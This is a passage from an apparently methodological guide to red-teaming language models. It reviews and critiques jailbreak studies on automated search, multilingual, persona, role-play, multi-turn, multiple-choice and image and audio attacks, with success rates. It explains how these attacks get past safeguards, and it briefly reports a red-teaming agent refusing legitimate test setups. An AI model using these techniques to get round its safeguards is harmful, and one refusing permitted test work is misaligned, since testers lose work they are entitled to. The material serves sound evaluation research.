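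*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) tested whether its successful prompts would work again by sending each one 100 more times at a temperature of 1. On average, text prompts drew a harmful reply 30% of the time, image prompts 25% and audio prompts 15%. Text prompts were most reliable on Claude Sonnet, at 46%, and least reliable on Gemini Pro, at 15%. The paper concludes that the method exploits randomness in the system rather than finding wordings that reliably cause harm.

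This may understate the effect of the changes. If the changes made no difference, and a request succeeded once in 500 tries by luck, the winning version would succeed about once in 500 tries when repeated. A repeat rate of 30% suggests that some versions work better than others, though part of that rate could come from requests that were easy to begin with.

Researchers disagree about how the success rate changes as the number of tries, N, grows. Early results seemed to follow a power law, which would let a developer forecast the rate after thousands of tries from a much smaller test. Feng and colleagues' beta curve makes a similar assumption. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that success rates do not follow a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that success speeds up at very large N, but the paper argues that this could come from the limited size of the datasets. Once only the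 hardest request in a small dataset is left, the chance that every try on it fails shrinks exponentially with each further try. A larger dataset would still have harder requests, which would slow the curve.

### Learning which combinations to try

By 2026, people had written down so many harmful requests and jailbreak tactics that the problem was often choosing which ones to combine. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a public collection of 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics. Their program picks a request and one or more tactics, and an attacker model turns them into an attack. For the library, the program might combine "ask for a sequel that doesn't exist" with "pretend to work for the publisher".

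There are more than 8 trillion ways to choose one request and two tactics. The main experiments used one tactic at a time, which leaves about 672 million combinations. A run of 10,000 trials covers roughly 0.0015% of them.

An earlier system, WildTeaming, had chosen combinations at random. Zymet and colleagues replaced the random choice with a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that divides a limited number of tries among options with unknown payoffs. (The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits.) "Contextual" means that it uses a description of each option, so a success with one tactic also raises its estimates for similar tactics. Each trial works as follows:

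1. The program draws 500 combinations at random.
2. It represents each request and tactic as ten numbers, chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A neural network with only 2,201 weights estimates how likely each combination is to succeed, and how uncertain that estimate is.
4. For each combination, the program draws a random score from a normal distribution with that mean and that uncertainty. It tries the combination with the highest score.
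5. The attacker writes the attack, the target replies, a judge records success or failure, and the network updates its estimates. A combination that succeeded is not used again.

Step 4 determines how much the program explores. Suppose one combination has an estimated success chance of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and another has 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The second will score higher about 25% of the time. Its estimate is lower but less certain, so trying it might be informative.

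The researchers tested a "subtle" version that explored more and an "aggressive" version that kept closer to what had worked. The table shows success rates over 10,000 trials.

| Target | Random combinations | Subtle bandit | Aggressive bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

The aggressive bandit more than doubled the success rate of random choice on all three models, and the subtle one raised it by a third to three quarters. However, the aggressive bandit's successes were more alike. Against Llama 3, it had 4,500 successes using 1,052 different requests, while random choice had 876 successes using 864. The subtle bandit had 1,552 successes but used 1,321 different requests, the most of the three, so a developer who wants varied training examples might prefer it.

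Some of what the bandit learned about one model was useful against another. An aggressive bandit trained on Mistral reached 25.4% on Llama 3 with no further training, almost three times the rate for random combination. A full run against Llama 3 took 100 to 120 GPU hours, about as long as random combination.

Zymet and colleagues report attack success rates on HarmBench of 100% for Mistral and 93.4% for Llama 3, well above those of PAIR and TAP. The program could attack each behaviour up to 150 times, and one success was enough for the behaviour to count. If each attempt had an independent 1.8% chance of success, 150 attempts would also give a rate of 93.4%. More attempts can also inflate the rate by giving the HarmBench classifier more chances to mistake a failed attack for a success.

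The scores for the other methods come from an earlier paper. Zymet and colleagues followed that paper's setup, so the fairest comparison is probably with its own method, AutoDAN-Turbo, which scored 67.2% on Llama 3.

### Agents that run the search

Testers can run these searches with open-source toolkits such as Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's garak. PyRIT provides multi-turn attacks, converters that change a prompt's form, and scorers that judge the replies. Zymet and colleagues built their experiments on PyRIT. Garak works more like a security scanner, with dozens of categories of ready-made tests and detectors that check the replies. A third tool, Promptfoo, takes its instructions from a configuration file.

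Someone still has to choose the attacks, set them up and interpret the results. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that does most of this work. The tester writes what she wants to test in ordinary language. The agent then picks from more than 45 kinds of attack and 450 ways of changing a prompt, runs the attacks and writes a report. All three authors work for Dreadnode, which makes the agent, so this is a vendor's account of its own product. Dheekonda also helped create PyRIT.

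In the paper's case study, the agent attacked Llama Scout, an open model that Meta released in April 2025. It ran 674 attacks on 68 goals in about three hours, using TAP, a related method called GAP, and Crescendo, which leads up to the harmful request over several turns. The attacks took 7,727 trials in all. According to the paper, the success rate was 85% and no person wrote any code.

The 85% matches 573 "findings" from 674 attacks, but the same table lists 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. Full and partial jailbreaks total 421, or 62%. The other 152 findings must be refusals, which matches the table's count of 152 low-severity findings. Counting only full jailbreaks, which took about 19 trials each, the success rate was 59.5%.

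The success rates reported for individual methods are also hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 85%. GAP and Crescendo each have a rate of 100% and TAP has 96%, so these rates must have a different denominator, perhaps goals instead of attacks.

Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged the replies, which could favour attacks that it scores as successful, whether or not the replies are harmful. The tool lets a person correct the judge's verdicts and then recalculates the totals. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automatic judges can misclassify replies or overestimate how serious they are.

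The claim that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours is also overstated. Three hours was enough for a small selection of attacks, but a full assessment takes days, according to the paper. The agent's choices weren't compared with an expert's. In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda says that skilled people are still better at long chains of reasoning and at finding new kinds of attack. He adds that the agent sometimes refuses to set up a legitimate test because the model running it treats the goal as harmful. A library could run into this problem if it asked a cautious agent to try to make its chatbot lie.

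Help Net Security points out that 85% on a mid-size open model is weak evidence about the leading models. Results for newer models are more mixed. Moshood and colleagues confirmed few failures in Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but their program didn't adjust its prompts based on the models' replies. OpenAI's internal searches, which used access that outsiders lack, found new jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra. Automated search can still jailbreak a leading model, but these results don't show how much it would cost an outsider.

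### Failures the judge doesn't recognise

A search can show that a failure is reachable within a stated number of queries. For example, the library might report that its program made the chatbot invent a citation after 340 queries, and that the same prompt did so again in 6 of 10 fresh conversations. Another tester could check this claim and repeat the search after a fix to see whether it now takes more queries, perhaps 3,000. The count applies only to this program and its seeds, since a better mutation operator might need just 20.

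A judge's mistakes do more damage in a search than in a fixed test. In a fixed test, a missed failure slightly lowers the measured attack success rate. In a search, the program also discards the prompt, so it never tries variants that might have made the failure more obvious. After a false alarm, the program keeps building on a prompt that didn't work.

Yu and colleagues compared several judges on 1,540 replies that people had labelled. Their own classifier, trained on similar replies, caught 94% of the jailbreaks. A rule that looked for common refusal phrases caught 34%, and OpenAI's moderation classifier caught 13%. The moderation classifier may have missed so many partly because a reply can help with a crime without containing an offensive word. A fuzzer that relied on this classifier would have thrown away most of its successful templates.

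Samvelyan and colleagues found the opposite error when they searched for prompts that made models help with cyberattacks. The automatic judge counted all 100 prompts in each grid as successes, while human experts counted 80% to 94%, depending on the model.

They also ran a harmless search for trivia questions that a small version of Llama 2 answers wrongly. The judge compared the small version's answers with those of a larger version. If both versions gave the same wrong answer, the search would drop the question.

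The library's catalogue script has a similar limitation. It looks up titles, so it would pass a reply that credited a real novel to the wrong author. The program could run for a week without keeping a prompt that caused this mistake. To find such errors, a librarian would have to read some of the replies that the script had passed.

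## Controlled comparisons: the same request in another language or role

A search keeps whatever works, so its best prompt may differ from the seed in topic, tone and length at once. The tester then knows that the prompt works, but not which change made the difference. To find out, she can use a *paired design*, in which she sends each base request in two versions that differ in one feature, such as the language, and compares the failure rates.

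Suppose the library asks its chatbot the same 100 questions in English and in Spanish. The chatbot invents a book in both languages on 3 questions, only in English on 2, and only in Spanish on 12. The failure rates are 5% and 15%. The difference comes entirely from the 14 questions with different results:

(12 − 2)/100 = 10 percentage points.

If language made no difference, each of the 14 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 would happen about 1.3% of the time (McNemar's test).

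Pairing prevents one set of requests from being easier than the other, but a translation may still be vaguer than the original. Replies also vary by chance, so the library should run the English version twice to see how often the result changes without a change of language.

### Why a refusal can depend on the wording

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two explanations for why a model may refuse a request but comply with another version of it.

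They call the first *competing objectives*. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions, and refuse certain requests, and an attack can bring these aims into conflict. For example, an attacker may tell the model to open its reply with cheerful agreement. The model tends to follow that instruction because it is harmless, and is then less likely to refuse the request, because refusals rarely follow such an opening in ordinary text.

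The second explanation is *mismatched generalization*. A model's general training covers much more varied text than its safety training, so the model may understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse. One such form is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on 32 harmful requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used or collected in their own red teaming. GPT-4 complied with 7 of them when told to begin its reply with agreement, 2 when told to begin with "Hello!", and 1 when the request had no added instructions. It complied with 8 when given rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal, and with none when those rules were reversed. These controls suggest that the content of the instructions mattered, not just the presence of extra text.

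When the requests were encoded in Base64, GPT-4 complied with 11 of the 32. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 1 and gave unclear replies to 29, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding. A more capable model can therefore be easier to attack. Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger won't solve either problem, and that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

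They couldn't inspect how the companies had trained their models, so their evidence is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two explanations a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for such failures are still not understood well enough. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for the second explanation from attacks that combine several techniques, based on the idea that a model may resist each technique separately but not the unfamiliar combination.

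### Requests in other languages

Mismatched generalization predicts more failures in languages that a model understands but its safety training hardly covers. Two studies tested this in 2023.

Yong, Menghini and Bach (*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, 2023) translated 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark into 12 languages with Google Translate. They translated GPT-4's replies back into English and labelled them by hand. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, 2023) had native speakers translate 315 requests into nine languages, then tested ChatGPT and the same version of GPT-4 that Yong's team tested. They used GPT-4 to judge the replies.

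Both studies grouped languages by how much text or data exists in them; a *low-resource* language has little. The table shows the success rate for a single language, averaged across each group.

| Study and target | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues, GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.4% | 8.3% | 35.2% |
| Deng and colleagues, GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |
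| Deng and colleagues, ChatGPT | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |

The best-known figure from Yong and colleagues is 79%, the share of requests that worked in at least one of four low-resource languages. Zulu had the highest success rate of any single language, at 53%. If success in each language were independent of success in the others, the combined rate would be 84%. The actual rate is close to that, so a refusal in one language was only weak evidence that GPT-4 would refuse the same request in another.

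The two studies differ widely on low-resource languages, but they chose different languages for that category. The first study classes Bengali as medium-resource and the second classes it as low-resource, yet GPT-4's rates for it were similar, at 13.3% and 12.7%. The rates for Arabic were also close, at 3.7% and 3.5%. This agreement is reassuring because the studies used different requests, translators and judges. The rates for Thai were further apart, at 10.4% and 5.1%.

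The amount of text available in a language also doesn't reliably predict how often a model will fail in it. ChatGPT failed on 18.1% of requests in Thai, a medium-resource language, but on 7.9% in Swahili, a low-resource one.

Deng and colleagues distinguish two threat models. A Bengali speaker may ask a question in her own language without trying to get around a safeguard, and her risk depends on the rate of unsafe answers in Bengali. An attacker with a translation tool can try every language, and at least one worked for 27% of requests on GPT-4 and 45% on ChatGPT.

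To reduce these failures, the researchers had ChatGPT generate training examples in English and translate them into the nine languages, then trained it on the results. The average failure rate in those languages fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. But when all the examples were about safety, average accuracy on two general tests fell from 46.7% to 35.3%. The researchers suggest that the short refusals in the training data may have caused this loss.

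### When the model doesn't understand

A translated request can fail because the model refuses it or doesn't understand it. Yong and colleagues recorded these outcomes separately. GPT-4's replies were unclear for about two thirds of requests in Hmong and Guarani. Sometimes the model only named the language or translated the request. In one case it took "script" to mean a play instead of a computer program.

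| Language | Harmful reply | Refusal | Unclear | Harmful share of clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% | 76% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% | 49% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% | 86% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% | 47% |

Attacks succeeded much less often in Hmong than in Zulu, even though GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the Hmong requests. Its poor command of Hmong therefore prevented far more harmful replies than its safety training did. The success rate could rise if a later version learned better Hmong without further safety training.

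The same problem is clearer in Vicuna, an open model with no specific safety training. Deng and colleagues recorded harmful replies to 57% of requests in English and 23% in Bengali, but 75% of the Bengali replies were incoherent or irrelevant, and only 2% were safe.

Poor translations could also distort the comparison. To check this, Deng and colleagues replaced the native speakers' translations with machine translations. ChatGPT's average failure rate rose slightly, from 10.2% to 11.2%. Yong and colleagues used machine translation throughout and suggest that later studies use requests written or translated by people.

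The judge may be weak in the language too. Both studies avoided this by translating the replies into English first, but a translation program can turn a muddled reply into a clear one, or the reverse. In an early test with 15 requests in 30 languages, Deng and colleagues' automatic judge agreed closely with human judges (kappa of 0.86). But the human judges had read the same machine translations, so the test could not detect translation errors.

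A reply can also comply with a request without being very useful. Yong and colleagues noticed that harmful replies in low-resource languages were less detailed than those from a role-play attack in English. They didn't grade replies for usefulness, and doing so might have shown a smaller gap between languages.

### Giving the model a role

Role-play naturally creates competing objectives. A model is trained on many stories whose characters say things their authors would not, and it is also trained to follow instructions such as staying in character, so a refusal would break both patterns.

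A role can also change what counts as a failure. If a patron asks the library's chatbot to play a bookseller in a story, he may want it to invent a novel. The invention becomes a failure if the reply leads him to think he can borrow the book. The judge needs a rule for such cases before the comparison begins. Otherwise, the failure rate may be higher in the role only because the judge counted fiction the patron had asked for.

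Deng and colleagues repeated their experiment with a popular role-play text from the internet, in which the model plays an amoral character. They left the text in English and added the translated requests.

| | ChatGPT, no role | ChatGPT, role | GPT-4, no role | GPT-4, role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 72.1% | 1.0% | 28.3% |
| Average of nine other languages | 10.2% | 80.9% | 6.0% | 40.7% |

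For ChatGPT, the role added about 71 percentage points in both rows. For GPT-4, it added 27 points in English and 35 in the other languages, so the role and the language together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. With the role in place, low-resource languages were no longer much worse than the others. When the researchers also translated the role-play text, ChatGPT's average fell from 81% to 59%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. They think this happened because ChatGPT no longer fully understood its instructions.

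The same role-play text had very different success rates on GPT-4 in other studies that used English requests. Yong and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-4 as Deng and colleagues, but found a rate of 56% on 520 requests. Wei and colleagues tested an earlier version and found rates of 75% on their 32 requests and 86% on a larger set of 317. A paired design measures the effect of a role on the requests tested, and the effect may be twice as large on another set.

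It also varies between models. The text never worked on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. This training also made Claude refuse a harmless control request in the same frame, and it gave little protection against other attacks. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of Wei and colleagues' 28 attacks succeeded on Claude.

In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) automated the choice of role. They used one request for each of 43 kinds of forbidden content. For each request, GPT-4 proposed five personas that would probably comply and wrote three prompts per persona. With three replies per prompt, this gave 1,935 replies from each target model. For comparison, they collected 20 replies to each request without a persona.

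| Target | Harmful replies without a persona | With a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.5% |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.0% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.9% |

Shah and colleagues describe the result for GPT-4 as a 185-fold increase, but the baseline was only about two flagged replies out of 860. The requests were also mild. One was about how somebody might spread their perspective widely, which a model can answer harmlessly without refusing. When the model has to answer as an aggressive propagandist, most of the harmful intent comes from the persona, so the comparison changes what the user is asking for as well as the role. A better control would be an open request for propaganda without a persona.

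The experiment still shows that these models would write such material in character. In a check against human labels, the judge missed about a third of the harmful replies, so the rates with personas were probably higher than reported.

### Giving the tester a persona

More recent work gives the persona to the attacker model instead of the target. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the multilingual study's) added personas to RainbowPlus, the grid search that keeps several prompts in each cell. The attacker model rewrote each prompt as a particular person might ask it. Two of the hand-written personas were experts with a motive to cause harm, and two were ordinary users.

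In another version, a language model invented a new persona to suit each prompt. A judge model scored how well the new and current personas fitted the prompt, and the program kept the higher-scoring one.

The first experiment used GPT-4o as attacker, target and judge, with 2,000 prompts per condition. In an expanded paper, *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on six models from three companies.

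| Persona | Success rate on GPT-4o (2025) | Average on six models (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 15.3% |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 25.7% |
| Political strategist | 18% | about 21% |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 14.3% |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 13.3% |
| Invented experts | 23% | 22.3% |
| Invented ordinary users | 15% | 16.0% |

Expert personas still had an advantage when tested on more models, but the small gain from the two fixed ordinary-user personas disappeared. Invented ordinary-user personas produced the most varied prompts in both experiments.

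Deng, Jha and colleagues suggest that a motive makes an attack more successful, while details such as age, home and family make prompts more varied. This is plausible, but four hand-written personas that differ in many ways can't establish it. For instance, the historical revisionist tends to set requests in the past. Successful prompts from the search without personas were also often set in the past, so the setting may matter more than the persona.

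The requests didn't always stay the same either. In one example, the search without a persona changed a request about women into one about race, while the search with the political strategist persona kept the original subject. A difference in results between those two prompts could come from the topic rather than the persona.

In the 2026 paper, 11 professional AI testers also wrote their own personas. Ten of them wrote at least one about themselves. They were more reluctant to push towards harmful content in the first person, and one said writing "I" felt too close. All were surprised by some of the prompts the program made from their personas. Everyone tried the persona tool last, after practising by hand and with predefined attack styles, so the study can't separate the tool's benefit from the effect of practice.

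*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)* (Morasso, Halimi and colleagues, 2026) adds personas to TAP, the branching search that drops weak prompts. PCAP gives each of six attackers an invented biography and two attack strategies, and rewrites the base request to suit that persona. The six then search in parallel until one succeeds. The researchers tested PCAP on GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, using 50 harmful requests and repeating each experiment three times.

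| Attacker model | Success rate, TAP → PCAP | Queries per request | Successful prompts per 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.7% → 97.3% | 56 → 90 | 1.3 → 3.3 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 88.7% → 98.7% | 37 → 169 | 2.8 → 1.2 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 41.0% → 98.0% | 69 → 136 | 0.6 → 1.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 69.3% → 99.3% | 53 → 99 | 1.5 → 2.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0% → 100% | 30 → 88 | 4.2 → 4.8 |

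PCAP runs six searches for each request, while TAP runs only one. If each search independently had a 57.7% chance of success, at least one of the six would succeed 99.4% of the time, even without personas. Real searches would gain less from repetition because some requests are harder than others, but the extra tries could still explain much of the increase.

The last column accounts for the extra queries, and four of the five attackers still did better with PCAP. Their improvement may come partly from starting afresh six times, which also helped PAIR. The fairest control would be six ordinary TAP searches per request.

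Morasso and colleagues also tested personas and strategies separately. Each helped, and combining them worked best. However, GPT-OSS 120B judged its own replies, and its judgments agreed only moderately well with a human annotator's (kappa of 0.65).

### Leading up to a request

A tester can also build up to a request over several turns, each message going slightly further than the last. Suppose a patron asks the library's chatbot about a real trilogy, then how a fourth volume might continue the story, then what that volume might be called, and finally whether the library has it. The chatbot's replies are now part of the text it continues, so it may treat the title it made up as a real book.

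To measure the effect of the build-up, the library would ask the same final question alone and at the end of the conversation. It should also ask the question after an equally long conversation on an unrelated topic, because the chatbot may make more mistakes in long conversations. In all three versions, the judge should score only the last reply. If an invented book at any point counted as a failure, the longer conversations would have more chances to fail.

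Experiments that send only one message can miss this kind of failure. Shah and colleagues, for example, scored only the first reply to each request, although their personas allowed an attacker to continue the conversation.

### Multiple-choice questions

The form of a question can matter even without a role or a long conversation. Suppose a patron asks the library's chatbot which of four invented titles is the sequel to a novel that has no sequel, and "none of these" is not an option. The chatbot may pick a title because the question seems to call for a choice, though it would have said that no sequel exists if the question had been open-ended.

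In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 questions in Chinese and translated them into English. Each question asked how to do something harmful and came with four harmful answers. They put every question into seven formats, from an open question to versions that asked the model to choose an answer, explain its choice or describe a procedure. They tested 14 models.

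Choosing a harmful answer may be less serious than explaining how to carry it out, so Chen and colleagues separately counted the replies that gave concrete, usable help. On average, the share of such replies rose from 4.7% for open questions to 53.4% when models had to choose an answer and explain it. In English, it rose from 5.0% to 51.7%.

Rates differed greatly between models. The table shows each model's highest rate across formats on the broader measure, which also counts replies that argue for a harmful option.

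| Target | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.0% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 43.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 72.3% | 96.7% |

Averaged over all the models, the highest rates in English were only 0.6 points lower than in Chinese, but the gap was 24 points for DeepSeek and 18 points in the opposite direction for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experiment covers newer models than the 2023 language studies, but neither English nor Chinese is a low-resource language, so the results don't show whether requests in Zulu or Hmong still cause as many failures.

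Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their formats differ in more than one way. The list of answers gives the model extra information, and some formats give stronger instructions than others. When the question also required a concrete procedure, many models became safer again, and the average rate in Chinese fell by 21 points. Perhaps requiring a procedure makes the question look more like the requests that models learned to refuse.

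The researchers also had three language models write new questions in Chinese. On these, Claude Sonnet 4's highest rate rose from 5.7% to between 57% and 99.7%, depending on which model wrote the questions. Some of these questions may have been less clearly harmful, and Chen and colleagues don't base their main conclusions on them.

Adding an option to refuse, or a safety reminder at the start, greatly reduced harmful replies from several of the more capable models, often to almost none. The library could add "none of these" to any form that asks its chatbot to choose a book.

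### One question in six versions

In a hypothetical test, the library asks the chatbot whether a certain novel has a sequel, when none exists. It asks in English, Spanish and Welsh, both with the question on its own and after asking the chatbot to play an old bookseller. It collects 100 replies to each of the six versions, each in a new conversation, and counts those that present an invented sequel as real.

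| | No role | Old bookseller |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 4% |
| Spanish | 2% | 6% |
| Welsh | 5% | 48% |

The average failure rate of the six cells is 11%, but the average that patrons experience could be much lower. If 90% of them ask in English without a role and only 0.2% ask the bookseller in Welsh, with the rest spread over the other versions, the overall rate might be about 1.4%. A patron who asks the bookseller in Welsh would still get an invented sequel almost half the time.

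Changing one feature at a time would also miss the problem. Compared with plain English, the role adds 3 percentage points and Welsh adds 4. If these effects added up, the last cell, which combines the role and Welsh, would be 8%.

Testing every combination can require a very large number of replies. Ten languages, ten roles and five question formats make 500 cells, or 50,000 replies at 100 per cell. The library could start with ten replies per cell, or use a grid search to look for the worst cells. With ten replies per cell, about six of the 500 cells would show three or more failures by chance even if the true failure rate were 5% everywhere, so the worst-looking cells would need a retest.

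## Controlled comparisons: images and speech

A tester can also keep a request the same and change the medium. Suppose the library lets patrons send its chatbot a photo of a book cover or ask questions by phone. The benchmark questions are all typed, so they can't show whether the chatbot invents more books when a patron sends a photo or speaks.

### How pictures and speech reach a language model

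A language model works with vectors, lists of numbers that represent tokens. To let it handle pictures, developers usually attach an *encoder*, a separate network that turns a picture into vectors. A *connector* then converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words, and the model processes them alongside the text. Many speech models work much the same way, with an encoder for sound. Others transcribe the speech first, so the language model gets the words but not the tone or accent.

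Images and speech add several ways for a model to fail. An attacker can change a pixel's brightness by a tiny amount, which isn't possible with a word. A picture can contain writing, and a voice carries tone, accent and background noise. An attacker can also split a request between picture and text. For example, a patron might send the cover of a novel that has no sequel and type "When did the next one come out?" The false assumption that the novel has a sequel appears only when the picture and text are combined. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), such combinations can get past safety mechanisms that would have worked on the picture or the text alone.

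Safety training may not cover image and speech inputs. Developers built many early open models by attaching an encoder to a language model that had already learned to refuse written requests. For MiniGPT-4, they trained only the connector between the two. The resulting model can understand a picture without having learned to refuse requests contained in it, an example of what Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalization.

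### Pictures adjusted pixel by pixel

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) first tested two existing automated text attacks on the open model Vicuna. The attacks could change up to 30 tokens and got Vicuna to produce a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of cases. Either Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak. To find out which, the researchers built test cases on an older model, GPT-2, using brute-force search to confirm that a successful text existed for each case. The better attack solved only 11% of these cases, and 31% when it could change ten times as many tokens. Its failure against Vicuna was therefore weak evidence that Vicuna was safe.

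Pictures were much easier to attack than text. No word lies halfway between "sequel" and "prequel", so a program searching through words must jump between them. With a picture, it can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the probability of a chosen reply, adjust all the pixels a little, and repeat. Starting from random noise and taking at most 500 steps, the researchers succeeded every time on three open models, one of which they tested in two versions.

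An attack counted as a success whenever the reply contained the chosen toxic phrase. This criterion is loose, since it would also count a reply that used the phrase and then called it a joke. The paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the other models, but its figures show that the others needed changes only about three to four and a half times as large.

The calculation requires the target's weights. An attacker who doesn't have them could optimise a picture on an open model and hope it also works on the target. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested this on more than 40 models and found it very hard to make pictures that transferred broadly. Some transferred partially between models that had started from the same weights. A perfect success rate on a small open model is therefore weak evidence that the same attack would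 work on a commercial chatbot.

Researchers have kept trying to make attacks that transfer between models. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) optimises images on MiniGPT-4 and tests them on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) also aims for transfer. The 2024 result may not hold for newer methods.

### Words shown as a picture

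Attackers without access to the weights can also use pictures. In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write 500 harmful questions on ten topics and checked them by hand. They turned each question into a picture of text and sent it with a harmless written message about the picture. The attack succeeded 82.5% of the time on average across six open models, much more often than typing the questions directly did.

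The attack also reworded each question and asked for a detailed answer, so it differed from the typed questions in more than the medium. After further experiments that varied the parts of the attack, Gong and colleagues still attribute its success to the picture. They think the connector gives a picture of a sentence roughly the same meaning as the typed sentence, but the model's safety training doesn't carry over to pictures.

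Developers can add a filter that looks for text in images. *Beyond Text* (2025) cites results on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, in which the original attack succeeded 36% of the time and a variant designed to get past GPT-4V's text detector succeeded 70% of the time. This suggests that the detector, rather than the model's training, had stopped many of the original attacks.

### Random changes to pictures and speech

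*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* also made random changes to pictures and recordings, and those that succeeded were less reliable when repeated than successful text prompts.

A random search of this kind doesn't show whether speed, noise or luck made the difference. To measure the effect of noise on its phone service, the library could record one person asking 100 questions. It could then play each recording twice unaltered, to allow for chance, and once with traffic noise added. Accents are harder to test because two speakers will also differ in pitch, speed and emphasis.

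Researchers have since built benchmarks for attacks on audio models, including *JALMBench* (2025) and *Audio Jailbreak* (2025). Some failures, such as GPT-4o imitating its users' voices, have no equivalent in text.

### The same request with and without a picture

In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), 26 experienced red teamers wrote 363 pairs of prompts about illegal activities, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Each pair used the same attack strategy, once in text alone and once with a picture. Seventeen people then rated the replies from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5, without knowing which model had written them or whether the prompt had included a picture.

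The team later ran the same prompts on a newer model from each of the four companies. The table gives the English results for both generations of models, as reported in *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026). Any rating above 1 counts as a successful attack, so the rates include mildly harmful replies.

| Target | Text only | With a picture | Difference in points |
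|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.1% | 8.4% | −21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.3% | 7.0% | −7.3 |
| Pixtral 12B | 63.6% | 61.2% | −2.4 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31.9% | 45.4% | +13.5 |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 18.6% | +0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 10.9% | −0.7 |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 45.5% | −9.9 |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 31.9% | +1.4 |

Among the older models, the picture versions were much less effective than text against GPT-4o and much more effective against Qwen VL Plus. Among the newer models, the medium made little difference except for Mistral's Pixtral Large, which failed more often on text alone.

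These averages are a weak test of attacks through pictures, because in 211 of the 363 pairs the picture was harmless and the harmful request was still typed. The text was inside the picture in only 89 pairs, and the other 63 combined a harmful picture with a harmless or ambiguous caption.

The two versions of a prompt also aren't always equivalent. In one pair, the text version asks for the home address of a named singer, while the image version shows her picture instead of naming her. A model that doesn't recognise her, or won't identify people from photos, won't give the address even if it would have answered the text version.

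### How three raters changed a trend

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), an earlier paper on the same two generations, reported that newer models had become less safe. The overall success rate had risen from 19% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5, and from 9% to 19% for the Claude models. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, the rate for GPT-5 is only 18%, slightly below GPT-4o's, and the Claude models' rates are almost the same.

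The earlier paper used twelve English-speaking raters for the newer models. The later paper also had twelve but kept only nine, to match the ages and genders of a Spanish-speaking panel. If both papers used the same ratings, as the counts suggest, the three omitted raters must have marked about half of GPT-5's replies as harmful, compared with 18% for the other nine.

The comparison between text and pictures is less sensitive to this problem because the same people rated both versions. GPT-5's rates for text and pictures were within about a point of each other in both papers, even though the overall rate was much higher in one.

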